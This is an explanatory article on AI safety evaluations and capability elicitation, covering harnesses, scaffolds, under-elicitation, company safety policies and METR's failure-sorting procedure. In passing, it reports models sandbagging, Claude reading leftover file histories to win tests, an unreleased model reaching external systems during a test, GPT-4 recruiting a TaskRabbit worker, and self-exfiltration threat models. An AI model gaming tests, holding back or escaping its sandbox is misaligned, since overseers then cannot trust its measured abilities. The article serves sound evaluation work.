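# Evaluation engineering and capability elicitation in AI safety testing

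## What do evaluation engineering and capability elicitation involve?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its own staff and sometimes outside testers test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and how it tends to behave. They give the model tasks and score what it does. Besides the model itself, the score also depends on the wording of the task, the tools the model can use, the amount of computing power, and any bugs in the testing software.

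Evaluation engineering means building and running these tests so that their scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Capability elicitation, usually shortened to "elicitation", means getting the best performance a finished model can reach. Both are also done outside safety testing. Companies that sell AI products write tests and tune prompts for commercial reasons, and some of the most detailed public advice, such as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, is written for product teams.

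### One task from start to finish

Older tests of language models mostly involved asking a question and checking the answer. In many current tests, the model acts as an agent, which means it works through many steps, uses tools and changes things on a computer. The documentation for *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute for writing and running such tests, includes a cybersecurity example. It is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player searches a computer system for a hidden string of text, the flag. The code fits on a screen, and nearly every line contains a decision that can change the score.

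The run begins with the task text, which tells the model that it is playing capture the flag, what a flag looks like, and that it should explore the system and submit what it finds. If the text leaves out something the scorer checks, a model can fail a task it is capable of doing. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a public set of command-line tasks for agents, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In one of them, the instructions asked for a query in one database language while the tests expected another. Other repairs dealt with outside software that had changed and with machines too small for the job. After all the repairs, the largest improvement for any pairing of model and agent program was 12.1%.

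Next the harness starts a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run commands without affecting the rest of the system. Testers choose its memory, its processor share and whether it can reach the internet. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, the harness and the Terminal-Bench tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources, in six steps from strict limits to none. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Part of the rise came from fewer infrastructure errors. Under strict limits, the system stopped any sandbox that exceeded its memory allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of runs failed because of such errors, against 0.5% with no limits. But most of those runs would have failed anyway. The success rate rose mainly once the sandbox had more than three times the recommended resources, because the agent could then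 install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory, which meant the benchmark was partly measuring the resource limits.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a scaffold, to turn that text into action. In the Inspect example, the model writes out its reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, and the loop repeats. More elaborate scaffolds also manage the model's memory when the conversation grows too long. The choice of scaffold matters enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and scaffold rather than for the model alone.

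The scaffold also determines which tools the model can call. Here the model has a command shell and Python. It cannot complete a task that needs a web page without some way to reach one. The UK AI Security Institute found that existing sandboxes could run Python code safely but might cut the agent off from the internet or the file system, so it built its own.

Testers also limit how long a run can continue. The example stops a run after 30 messages, but testers can also cap time, cost or tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. A cap on tokens is called a token budget. A run that hits a limit normally counts as a failure, however close the model was to succeeding. Models differ a good deal in how many tokens they use, so a budget that is ample for one model may cut off another. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens,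 while its Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The benchmark's maintainers now give every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

When the model thinks it has the flag, it submits an answer. The example allows three attempts, and that number is a bigger decision than it looks. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try. Its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which testers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three tries, the two figures are about 98% and 42%. A company that wants a dependable customer-service agent cares about the lower one. For an attacker who can retry at little cost, the higher one is closer to the truth. (Retries within a single run are not quite independent, since the model can see what it has already tried.)

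The scorer then grades the submission. In this case it only checks whether the flag appears in the answer, so there is little room for error, but other scorers are more error-prone. When Anthropic first ran its Opus 4.5 model on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published scientific results, the model scored 42%. A researcher found that the scorer was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the increase does not show how much each change contributed. A second language model often grades free-text answers, but Inspect uses the model under test as the grader unless the tester names another.

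Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Testers can see from a score that a run failed, but they need to read the transcript to find out why and to tell real failures from broken tests. Reading it can also reveal undeserved successes. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude had looked through the file history left over from earlier runs. Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

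One run of each task is rarely enough for a reliable score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with three models and two scaffolds. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from one pass may be luck. Some variation remained even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

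The evaluation harness is the software that hands out the tasks, runs the model's actions, records them and scores the results. The term "harness" is used loosely, and Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness". The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions according to which part changed. If the task text, tools or sandbox change, old runs are void and everyone must run the model again. If only the scorer changes, testers can regrade the runs they already have.

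### What elicitation adds

A tester could take default settings throughout and report whatever comes out. Elicitation starts from the suspicion that the defaults undersell the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a set of experiments, carried out after training, that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities. Testers have five levers:

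- Prompts, for example instructions to plan first or to break a task into parts.
- Tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access.
- Scaffolds, which can lead the model through rounds of revision or have several copies of it criticise each other's work.
- Test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on the task. Testers can raise it with a longer token budget, a higher "reasoning effort" setting, or several candidate answers from which they choose the best.
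- Fine-tuning, further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. This takes access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a service for modifying them, and outside testers do not always have either.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, points out that testers need not elicit the most a model can do, only the level of performance relevant to what they want to measure. For a shopping assistant, that may be typical performance. In safety work, it is usually the upper limit, since a determined attacker will also write careful prompts and supply good tools.

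Finding each model's best performance can conflict with comparing models fairly, because a prompt given to every model may suit one of them badly and reveal little about what that model could do. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be identical across models, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The network also warns that testers can tune prompts so closely to particular tasks that the scores no longer hold beyond those tasks.

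### Ability and tendency

All of this concerns what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether it could carry out a harmful activity if somebody wanted it to. A behavioural evaluation (NAAIMES uses the term "propensity evaluation") measures what the model tends to do. The capture-the-flag task tests ability, because the model has instructions to break in. In a behavioural version, evaluators might ask the model to fix a slow website and watch whether it breaks into a neighbouring system to do so.

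Measurements of a model's behaviour and its skill can distort each other. If a model declines a hacking task, that is evidence of how it behaves rather than how skilled it is, yet a careless harness records a zero, the same score as a failed attempt. NAAIMES therefore asks testers to document whether a model's safeguards were on and any attempts they made to get round them.

Dangerous-capability tests also differ from general benchmarks in where their tasks come from. Beth Barnes, who co-founded the testing organisation METR, described her team's approach in a podcast interview, Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The team starts with a threat model, an account of how something very bad might happen, and works out what the AI would have to do. In a scenario where an AI system copies itself and runs without human control, it would have to find computers to run on, perhaps by paying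 criminals for servers while a government tries to stop it. The team then looks for a task that it can code, repeat and legally run. Each step makes the task less like the original threat. The most realistic version might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so testers mostly use many shorter tasks and argue about how well these represent the long one.

### Where the practice came from

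Shared harnesses were first built to solve a problem unrelated to safety. Research groups kept rewriting the code for running one another's benchmarks, and the rewritten versions gave different results. EleutherAI, an open research group, built a common harness so that anyone could run any benchmark on any model in the same way. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes what they learned from maintaining it for three years. In its most striking example, GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, scored 72.4% on a set of science questions with one common question format and 26.5% with another. Nearly all the questions have four options, so the lower score is about what guessing would give. Yet switching to the second format raised the newer Mistral-7B's score on a harder set of similar questions from 50.1% to 72.4%.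 These models are long out of date, but the results explain why testers stopped treating the prompt as a minor detail.

The best-known early demonstration of elicitation came in 2022. In January, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added eight worked examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt of a large Google model. The model then achieved the best result known at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. A few months later, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step". With no change to the model itself, an OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic test and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Current reasoning models write out such steps without being prompted to, so adding that sentence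 is unlikely to help as much today.

The following year Barnes's group tested GPT-4 for autonomous abilities before OpenAI released it. As Barnes recalled it to Filan, the testers could not fine-tune the model and had to improvise. GPT-4 was bad at using web pages, but they expected better browsing software to arrive soon, so a person acted as the browser. The model could ask this person to describe the page, click, or type text into a box. When it referred to text that was not there, the testers corrected it and let it continue, because they thought training would soon remove this fault. Even with this help the model failed at the next obstacle, and they took that as a soft upper bound on its abilities. Barnes did not call the method rigorous. It assumed that OpenAI had already tuned the model sensibly and that no easy, large improvement remained to be found.

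The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect in May 2024. Its open licence lets anyone change or resell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Inspect divides every test into a dataset, a "solver" that produces answers, and a scorer. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, and it includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Written standards have developed more slowly. NIST, the US standards agency, published a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, noting that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

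### Benchmarks and protocols

Barnes's distinction between benchmarks and protocols explains why good software is not enough. She said a benchmark is usually just a dataset, whereas the protocols her group tries to write are procedures to follow from beginning to end. Testers first use a development set of practice tasks to improve prompts and scaffolds and to remove spurious failures, which are easily fixed and reveal little about the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate test set, while watching for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

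Keeping the test set separate from the development set answers the objection that a clever enough prompt can supply the tester's own thinking, which is then credited to the model. Filan raised this objection about a famous episode in the GPT-4 tests, in which the model got a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, after a hint that the worker might be useful. Barnes replied that a prompt is fair if it helps across a wide range of tasks its author did not tune it on, because anyone could then use it all the time. Success after a hint for one particular task is much weaker evidence. Ideally, she added, the test set should differ from the development set about as much as the real world differs from the test set. This is hard to achieve, and testers can only guess whether they have done it.

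NAAIMES gives rough proportions for question-based tests: two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It describes tuning and reporting on the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. METR has published a task suite and elicitation guidelines to accompany an example protocol. It acknowledges that the score can be too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure that testers can spot, or too high if they wrongly treat a real limitation as spurious.

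## Why is under-elicitation treated as a central risk?

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, such as breaking into a practice computer. A failure shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that token budget. Because a better setup might have worked, even many failures never quite show that the model can't do the task.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), safety cases for advanced AI typically rest on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. An argument that the model lacks the ability (an "inability argument") relies on failed attempts, so any weakness in the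 test setup weakens the argument. Under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that shows less than it could do with reasonable effort, makes such arguments look stronger than they are.

Developers can rely on a low score when deciding whether to release a model or add safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its listed capability levels as an acceptable risk to develop and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models distilled or fine-tuned from one that the company has judged to be below its "High" danger level, unless the company has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. (Distilling means training a new model on the outputs of an older one.) If testers underestimated the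 older model, the models derived from it may escape scrutiny too.

The asymmetry has limits, because a success can be false, for example when the model memorised the answer. A genuine success may also show less than it seems to, because the test task is usually easier than the real threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some of the company's tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability but can't establish that a model has reached it. A model that hacks a poorly defended practice network may still be unable to hack a bank. The same gap makes failures more informative, since a model that can't hack the practice network is unlikely to hack the bank. But that inference holds only if the model failed for lack of ability, rather than because its tools were broken or its budget was too small.

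### METR's three reasons

In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks testers to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than what it can do as it is. METR gives three reasons.

One reason under-elicitation matters is that somebody may modify the model. Anyone could do this if the developer publishes the weights; otherwise, a thief or an employee with the right access could. They could train away the model's refusals or train it further on the harmful task, and evaluators would learn little about the modified model from testing the original.

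Inventive users are a risk even if the weights stay with the developer. METR points out that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and many people will try many approaches on a widely released model. Google DeepMind similarly writes that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than its own staff, so for that ability it may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. The exception seems reasonable, and the argument from inventive users is weaker where the developer is also the most determined user.

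METR's remaining reason is that a developer might dishonestly adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This deception is harder when outside testers actively try to improve the model's performance. A model might also hold back without its developer's involvement, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

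METR does not present these arguments as experimental findings. It describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it wrote them. Its target is the performance that "moderate" elicitation could reach. Testers have to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and they need not rule out that another team would find a way after trying a hundred strategies.

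### A worked example

Suppose a company decides that any model able to solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. Its testers find that a model solves 35%, so the company releases it without those safeguards.

Suppose that better prompts and tools would have raised the model's score by 8 percentage points, to 43%. The decision would stand. If they would have raised it by 36 points, to 71%, the company has released a dangerous model without the safeguards its own rule requires. The testers saw 35% in both cases and can't tell from that score which case they are in. Both gains are plausible, since extra computing resources added a few points on Terminal-Bench and Kojima's added sentence raised arithmetic scores by far more.

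Running more tasks reduces sampling error but not the error from a poor setup. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of a 35% score is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 4.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 44%. With 1,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 32% to 38%. Both intervals are wholly below the threshold, but they apply only to the model's performance in this setup. Testers can therefore become more certain of a score that leads to the wrong decision.

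How much this matters depends on how far the model is from the threshold. Here the margin is 15 points, so any larger elicitation gap (the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach) reverses the decision. With either gain, a model that measured 10% would stay below the 50% threshold, while one that measured 45% would cross it. Testers therefore need to work much harder on elicitation for a model close to the threshold than for one far below it.

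Companies try to build in a margin for this. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In the example, an alert line at 30% would have prompted a closer look. It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, prescribed a sixfold buffer for further growth in training. The company dropped the figure a year later because the science of evaluations "is not currently mature enough" to support confident predictions about it, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

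The gap can also grow after the test, as people invent better elicitation techniques for a model already in use. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version before its 2026 rewrite, allowed for this by treating six months of accumulated elicitation improvements as grounds for a full new assessment, even if the model had not changed. Anthropic counted in calendar months because it could not measure the improvements directly.

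### How rules and company policies adopted the argument

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they would test for and manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on elicitation in seven of the policies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) and none in the other five (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA).

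The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, also treats under-elicitation as a risk. Its Appendix 3.2, as reproduced by METR, requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with the Code, the testing must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model.

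| Document | Whose abilities or uses should testing reflect? | Methods it lists | How it handles doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 (July 2025) | Potential misusers and the expected use | Test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts | Signatories minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A realistic attacker, possibly with stolen weights | Scaffolds, fine-tuning, expert prompts, a model without safety training | Anthropic acts as if the model has passed the threshold |
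| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No elicitation clause | None | Anthropic publishes its reasoning about the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The adversary in the threat model | Highest settings, a model that almost never refuses, best available scaffolds, fine-tuning if the weights will be public | OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Systems that people will probably build with the model | Scaffolds, test-time compute, "other augmentations" | Alert thresholds and a safety buffer |

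The Code has the most demanding wording, but its force is limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission planned to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). "State of the art" is also a relative standard, so a company can meet it and still underestimate its model's capabilities if the whole field elicits poorly.

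Of the current company policies in the table, OpenAI's has the most concrete clause. An outsider with access to the test records could check whether the company used its highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refused. Google DeepMind writes that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding", which would be much harder to check, and its clause mentions neither fine-tuning nor the removal of refusals. The clause is still somewhat more specific than the previous version, which did not name test-time compute or tie the testing to particular threats.

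Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2025 policy required it to demonstrate that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. The 2026 policy has no equivalent requirement. Anthropic instead promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish regular Risk Reports. Anthropic says it made the broader change because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong argument for safety. Fixed methods do go out of date quickly in this field, but it is easier to see whether a company fine-tuned a model than whether its effort was "significant". Anthropic also addresses risk assessment in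 a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. That may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they found that discretionary phrases such as "as appropriate" limited what outsiders could verify. The scores cover only what companies promise in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

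### Anthropic's 2024 statement

Even a company with an explicit policy can miss simple steps. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed several ways it had fallen short, including that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting" (policy updates page, Anthropic, 2026). Best-of-N means keeping the best of several answers. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning, and Wei and colleagues had made it public more than two years before the review.

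Anthropic said it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report, believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and had begun to track such gaps systematically. It may well have been right about the risk, since a model that tests far below a danger threshold can still be below it after a fairly large elicitation gap is closed. But the statement doesn't include scores with and without the missing techniques, so readers cannot check that judgement.

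The same review helps explain how such gaps arise. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and it said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. A rule that requires frequent testing can make the tests less careful, because frequency and care both take time from the same staff.

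### What overestimates cost

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk. Suppose in the worked example they spend months writing a separate hint for every task and reach 71%, when no plausible attacker could get beyond 43%. The company then holds back a useful model or adds restrictions that hinder legitimate users. And if testers declare model after model dangerous and no harm follows, people may stop listening to them.

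Which error to lean towards depends on how likely each is and how much harm it does. Let *p* be the probability, after testing, that a model is above the danger threshold. Let *M* be the harm from missing a dangerous model and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Restricting the model is the better choice on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, restriction is better when *p* is above 1%. That figure rises to 20% if a miss does four times as much harm, and to 50% if the two are equally harmful.

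The case for leaning towards overestimates is that *M* is much larger than *F* for the harms these tests are about. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can usually end an unnecessary delay by testing again, but it can't call back weights it has published. Developers also have more commercial reason to look for mistakes in an alarming result that is holding up a product than in a reassuring one.

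METR builds the same preference into its procedure. Testers may repair a trivial failure and run the task again, or count it as a success, but they should not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. They may throw out a surprisingly high result only if they have specific evidence that the model had memorised the task.

The difference in harm between a missed danger and a false alarm shrinks when caution is more disruptive, which depends on what a company does with an uncertain result. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not rule out the next danger threshold, it had to add stronger safeguards and could then still sell the model. At "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's framework, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm there is far more disruptive.

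OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Later that month it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that caution at this level can interrupt some of a company's most important work. It doesn't show that OpenAI overestimated anything, and the tightening also followed an incident in which an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test.

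Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI notes that models with strong cybersecurity skills can help defenders as well as attackers, so holding one back may leave some systems unprotected for longer. Anthropic argues more broadly in its 2026 policy that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but the argument is especially strong for false alarms, which create that risk without preventing any harm.

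Evaluators can limit both errors by deciding in advance whose effort the test should imitate. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted only techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", excluding those that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, takes into account an attacker's budget and other obstacles, such as access to restricted materials. A result that depends on an unlikely hint or an enormous computing budget then counts towards the score only if the threat model includes someone who could supply it.

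Underestimating a model's abilities matters less once a company stops arguing that the model is safe because it can't do dangerous things. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed to reporting separately on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. But a company that assumes its model is dangerous and relies on safeguards has to show that attackers can't get past them, and that claim also rests on failed attempts, in this case to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined.

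## How can a tester tell a broken test from an incapable model?

A model can score zero because it misunderstood a software flaw or because it never received the second half of its instructions, and the score alone doesn't show which. Testers who want to rely on failures as evidence of what a model can't do therefore have to find out what caused them and decide which ones to fix.

### METR's procedure

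METR's elicitation guidelines set out a fixed sequence for this, starting with basic elicitation. Testers give the model at least some fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, then put it in the best scaffold available. The model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and keep working when a task involves more text than it can take in at once. Testers use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold if there are several. The new model also shouldn't be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as using tools in the right format. If it is, the most likely explanation is a bad setup.

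Testers then run the model on the development set, the tasks they may practise on, and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easily fixed, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Testers repair all of them | Testers repair all of them |
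| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Testers try in good faith to improve the model or scaffold | Testers leave them in the score |
| Tradeoff: easily fixed for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its browsing tool misreads some websites | Testers look for a reasonable general fix, or decide to patch each case | Testers leave them in the score, unless they decided to patch each case |

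Software bugs always count as spurious failures rather than real ones. To decide whether a bad habit in the model itself is also spurious, METR suggests checking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the failure, and whether it recurs in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard a task is, a line in the prompt may fix the problem. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, its poor judgment is a real limitation.

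The browsing tool's failures can be hard to classify. When the tool garbles one website, the failure looks like a bug, but METR calls it a tradeoff because the next site may need a different fix. Testers could keep adding special cases that help only with the current tasks.

Testers repeat the cycle of running, sorting and repairing until no spurious failures remain on the development set and they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or at least the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. They run the test set only after meeting these conditions. Real failures on the test set still count as failures. If a failure is spurious, testers can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch over the problem and continue the run from that point, or count the run as a success.

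An outside reviewer can check this work from the transcripts. Every run counted as a failure needs a summary of what happened and an acceptable reason for not fixing the weakness behind it, for example that the testers tried and failed to fix it on the development set.

METR also lists warning signs in the scores. As tasks get harder, the success rate should fall gradually from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Failures on easy tasks may point to poor elicitation, and successes on the hardest may mean that a lucky guess is enough. Large variation between runs is another warning sign. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of a ten-point task, the instructions may have two reasonable readings, or something may be crashing. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers tuned too closely to the development tasks. None of these signs proves a fault,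 since a model can be good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones, but testers can use them to decide where to look. Testers should also run an older, familiar model through the whole procedure to check that it scores as expected.

The rules are stricter for suspicious successes. Testers may alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if the code has a clear bug, or if people who attempt the task again find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

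### A worked repair

Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks once each and solves 30. The testers read the transcripts of the 70 failures. In 28 of them, the harness had cut off the output of a long command, removing something the model needed. The testers repair the harness and rerun those 28 tasks. The model solves 14, so its score rises from 30% to 44%.

METR's rules would also have let the testers count all 28 runs as successes, which would have given 58%. The other 14 runs contained a fault but would have failed even without it. With a danger threshold of 50%, the choice between the two permitted repairs decides whether the model crosses it. Counting the runs as successes is quick and errs towards caution, but the result is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate.

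Rerunning only the failures also biases the score upward, because results vary from run to run. Here, 28 failures were rerun, while the 30 successes kept their first result. In the extreme case where the missing output did no harm and every run had an independent 30% chance of success, rerunning the 28 failures would still produce about eight successes and raise the score to 38%. Testers can avoid this bias by rerunning every task in which the harness cut off output, including those the model solved.

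The testers have removed only one cause, and 56 failures remain. One fault can also hide another, so some of the 14 runs that failed again may have got further than before and then hit a different bug.

### Two of METR's own evaluations

In 2024, METR ran out of time with many such failures still unfixed. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, on multi-step tasks between late August and early September. The models reasoned and planned well, but in basic scaffolds they had trouble using tools and responding to feedback. When a scaffold had them advise other agents, they performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

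METR qualified that ranking by adding that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the models' capabilities, because the models reasoned well, a little work on the scaffold had produced large gains, and failures that looked fixable were still common after that work. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that METR expected its results to be underestimates because the agents had limited computing time and the testers had little time to improve the scaffolds.

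The group was right not to give an upper bound, but that doesn't mean the models were far better than their scores. Discussing a later test of the full o1 model, one of the group's researchers said that the criteria for a "spurious" failure were rather broad. He estimated from experiments with earlier models that a little effort would fix about half of these failures. Calling a failure spurious is therefore partly a prediction that it can be fixed, and testers can check that only by trying to fix it.

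A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR reported this measure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff read many failed runs by hand and found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed something the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This change was small compared with the range of statistical uncertainty, 75 minutes to almost six hours, and it didn't alter METR's risk assessment. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs.

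Outside testers can't find every fault themselves, because a fault in how a developer serves its model may leave nothing unusual in a transcript. Eight days after METR first received access to a version of this model, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR depended on OpenAI to mention the bug, and it sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days after the warning.

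### What 6,390 transcripts contained

The UK AI Security Institute systematically read transcripts of nine models from two unnamed developers attempting capture-the-flag tasks. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Newer models did better by the usual measure, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

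Staff read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then looked for each oddity more widely, using transcript lengths, tool call counts, keyword searches, and a second language model that labelled individual messages.

The worst fault was visible in the transcript lengths. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks the model had never tried.

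Refusals lower a best-of-ten score more when they are concentrated on certain tasks than when they occur at random. Suppose a model solves a task half the time when it tries, but refuses 30% of attempts at random. Its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.65^10, or nearly 99%, so the refusals barely affect its score. If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it can't score above 70%, however skilled it is. In a sample of ten failed attempts, each at a different task, B4 hardly used its command line or Python on seven. This suggests that its refusals are concentrated on certain tasks, though the sample is small.

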